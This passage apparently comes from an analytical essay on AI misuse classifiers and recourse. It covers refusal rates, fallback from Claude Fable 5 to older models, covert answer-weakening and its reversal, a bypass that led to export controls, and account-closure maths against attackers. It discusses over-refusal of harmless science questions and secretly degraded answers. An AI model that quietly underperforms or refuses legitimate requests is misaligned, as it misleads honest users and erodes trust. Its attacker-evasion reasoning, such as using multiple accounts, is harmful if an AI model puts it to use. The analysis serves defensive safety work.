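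A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges gives another reason to combine the probe with a classifier. Together they stopped more attacks than either did alone, and their errors were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. But the attackers in those recordings weren't trying to defeat the probe, and an attacker who adapts would look for prompts that get past both.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025, but the 2025 figure was a statistically uncertain increase in a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their version of the earlier design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the drop on comparable measurements is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade.

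Still, a refusal rate of 0.05% is very low. Out of 10,000 requests, about 550 are checked a second time and 5 are refused. A single filter that refused everything the probe flagged would have refused all 550. The low average depends on the narrow subject, however, because most people never ask about anything close to these weapons. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists probably get more of the refusals.

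### Fallback and Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters on a much wider range of subjects. It also gave a small group of security organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, called Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said its cautiously tuned filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

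Fallback makes each mistake cheaper, which changes how often a filter should intervene. The earlier rule was to refuse when $pC > (1-p)c$, which compares the expected cost of a harmful answer with that of a wrongful refusal. With fallback, both costs become differences between two models:

$$p\,(C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}}) \;>\; (1-p)\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v$ is the value of each model's answer to an honest user. Suppose that $C$ is 1,000 times $c$, that the older model's answer is worth 90% as much as the new one's, and that the older model can't give the harmful help. The threshold then falls from about 0.1% to about 0.01%. A developer with a good fallback should therefore flag many more requests than one who can only refuse, even though more of the flagged requests will be harmless.

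That calculation depends on the older model being unable to give the dangerous help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete such requests. According to the system card, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's tests because the classifiers sent the tasks to Opus 4.8. So where the filter works, fallback leaves roughly the danger that the older model already posed.

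Users soon reported false alarms. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, wrote that the model couldn't explain what a prion is without passing the question to the older one. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had said at launch that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the older model for the time being.

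Fable drew stronger criticism for how it handled requests about building advanced AI systems, which was to give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest from researchers, it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, adding that users "may experience more false positives" as it refined the classifiers.

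Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because they can be probed, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. In two-stage terms, a visible flag gives the attacker recourse too, because someone who sees which wordings set off the filter can try others. The filter therefore needs a wider margin.

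The argument is sound but incomplete, because counting false positives doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it. Weakening answers without notice also gives every other user some reason to doubt the answers they receive. A few hidden mistakes can therefore do more harm than a larger number of visible ones.

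### Retraining after a bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to withdraw a product, and that no developer could offer perfect resistance.

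Access returned on July 1. By then the company had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is the same trade-off as in worst-case training.

It is unclear whether the extra protection justified this downside. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, so for this behaviour $C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero.

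Anthropic says that blocking such requests provides a safety margin. The filter stops requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that slightly weakens it lets only those through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for earlier releases. The idea resembles choosing a loss that grows slowly outside the uncertainty set, and it works against attacks that gradually push back the filter's boundary. A universal jailbreak would get even the most dangerous requests past the filter. Nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one before the launch.

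Later changes narrowed some filters and added other kinds of recourse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Flagged questions about biology, chemistry and AI development now go to a newer model, Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic outright blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It also charges for some requests refused before any output, to make coordinated probing more expensive. It charges only in the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest, because honest users are also charged when their requests are refused by mistake.

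The safeguards remain "intentionally broad", and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. However, it has announced a programme that gives approved biologists access without the biology and chemistry filters. Vetting users can separate toxicologists from poisoners, as long as the vetting is hard to cheat.

### Waiting before release

A developer can also wait before making the first decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that whether an AI system can be misused depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He also disclosed in the essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic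 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay in Johnson's title is a separate measure that concerns training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

In the two-stage formula, the loss from releasing a model depends on the best response still available afterwards, which is why weak filters can delay a release. As models become more capable, each harmful request that a filter misses does more damage, so a filter that was good enough for the last model may not be good enough for the next. Delaying the release keeps every later option open, but honest users go without the model in the meantime.

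### Where recourse fails

Most recourse comes only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a provider notices each harmful answer with probability $q$ and closes the account the first time it does. The attacker gets $1/q$ harmful answers on average, or ten if $q$ is 10%. Perfect detection reduces this to one. For fraud, where each answer does a little damage, cutting thousands of answers to one solves most of the problem. If one answer is enough to help someone build a weapon, closing the account or retraining the filter afterwards achieves little.

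A provider can lower an attacker's chance of success by acting on failed attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.1%, the filter flags every failure, and the provider closes an account after 20 flags. An attacker with one account then has about a 2% chance of success, compared with 63% for someone who can make 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who can open 50 accounts again has a 63% chance. The rule would also close some honest users' accounts. For example, a toxicologist whose questions set off the filter one time in four would lose their account after about 80 questions.

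A filter that checks the answer as the model writes it acts sooner, but the user may already have read the text before the flag. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may underestimate the attackers' success. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound.

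All of these measures require the developer to control the computer that runs the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the developer can't close accounts, switch users to another model or withdraw the copies. A company that publishes weights can still filter the version it hosts, but an attacker has no reason to use that version. In the formula, $\mathcal{Y}(x,z)$ then contains only the option of doing nothing, so the problem is the fixed one again, and the developer has to judge the model by its refusals alone. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, refusals alone stopped 14% of the attacks.
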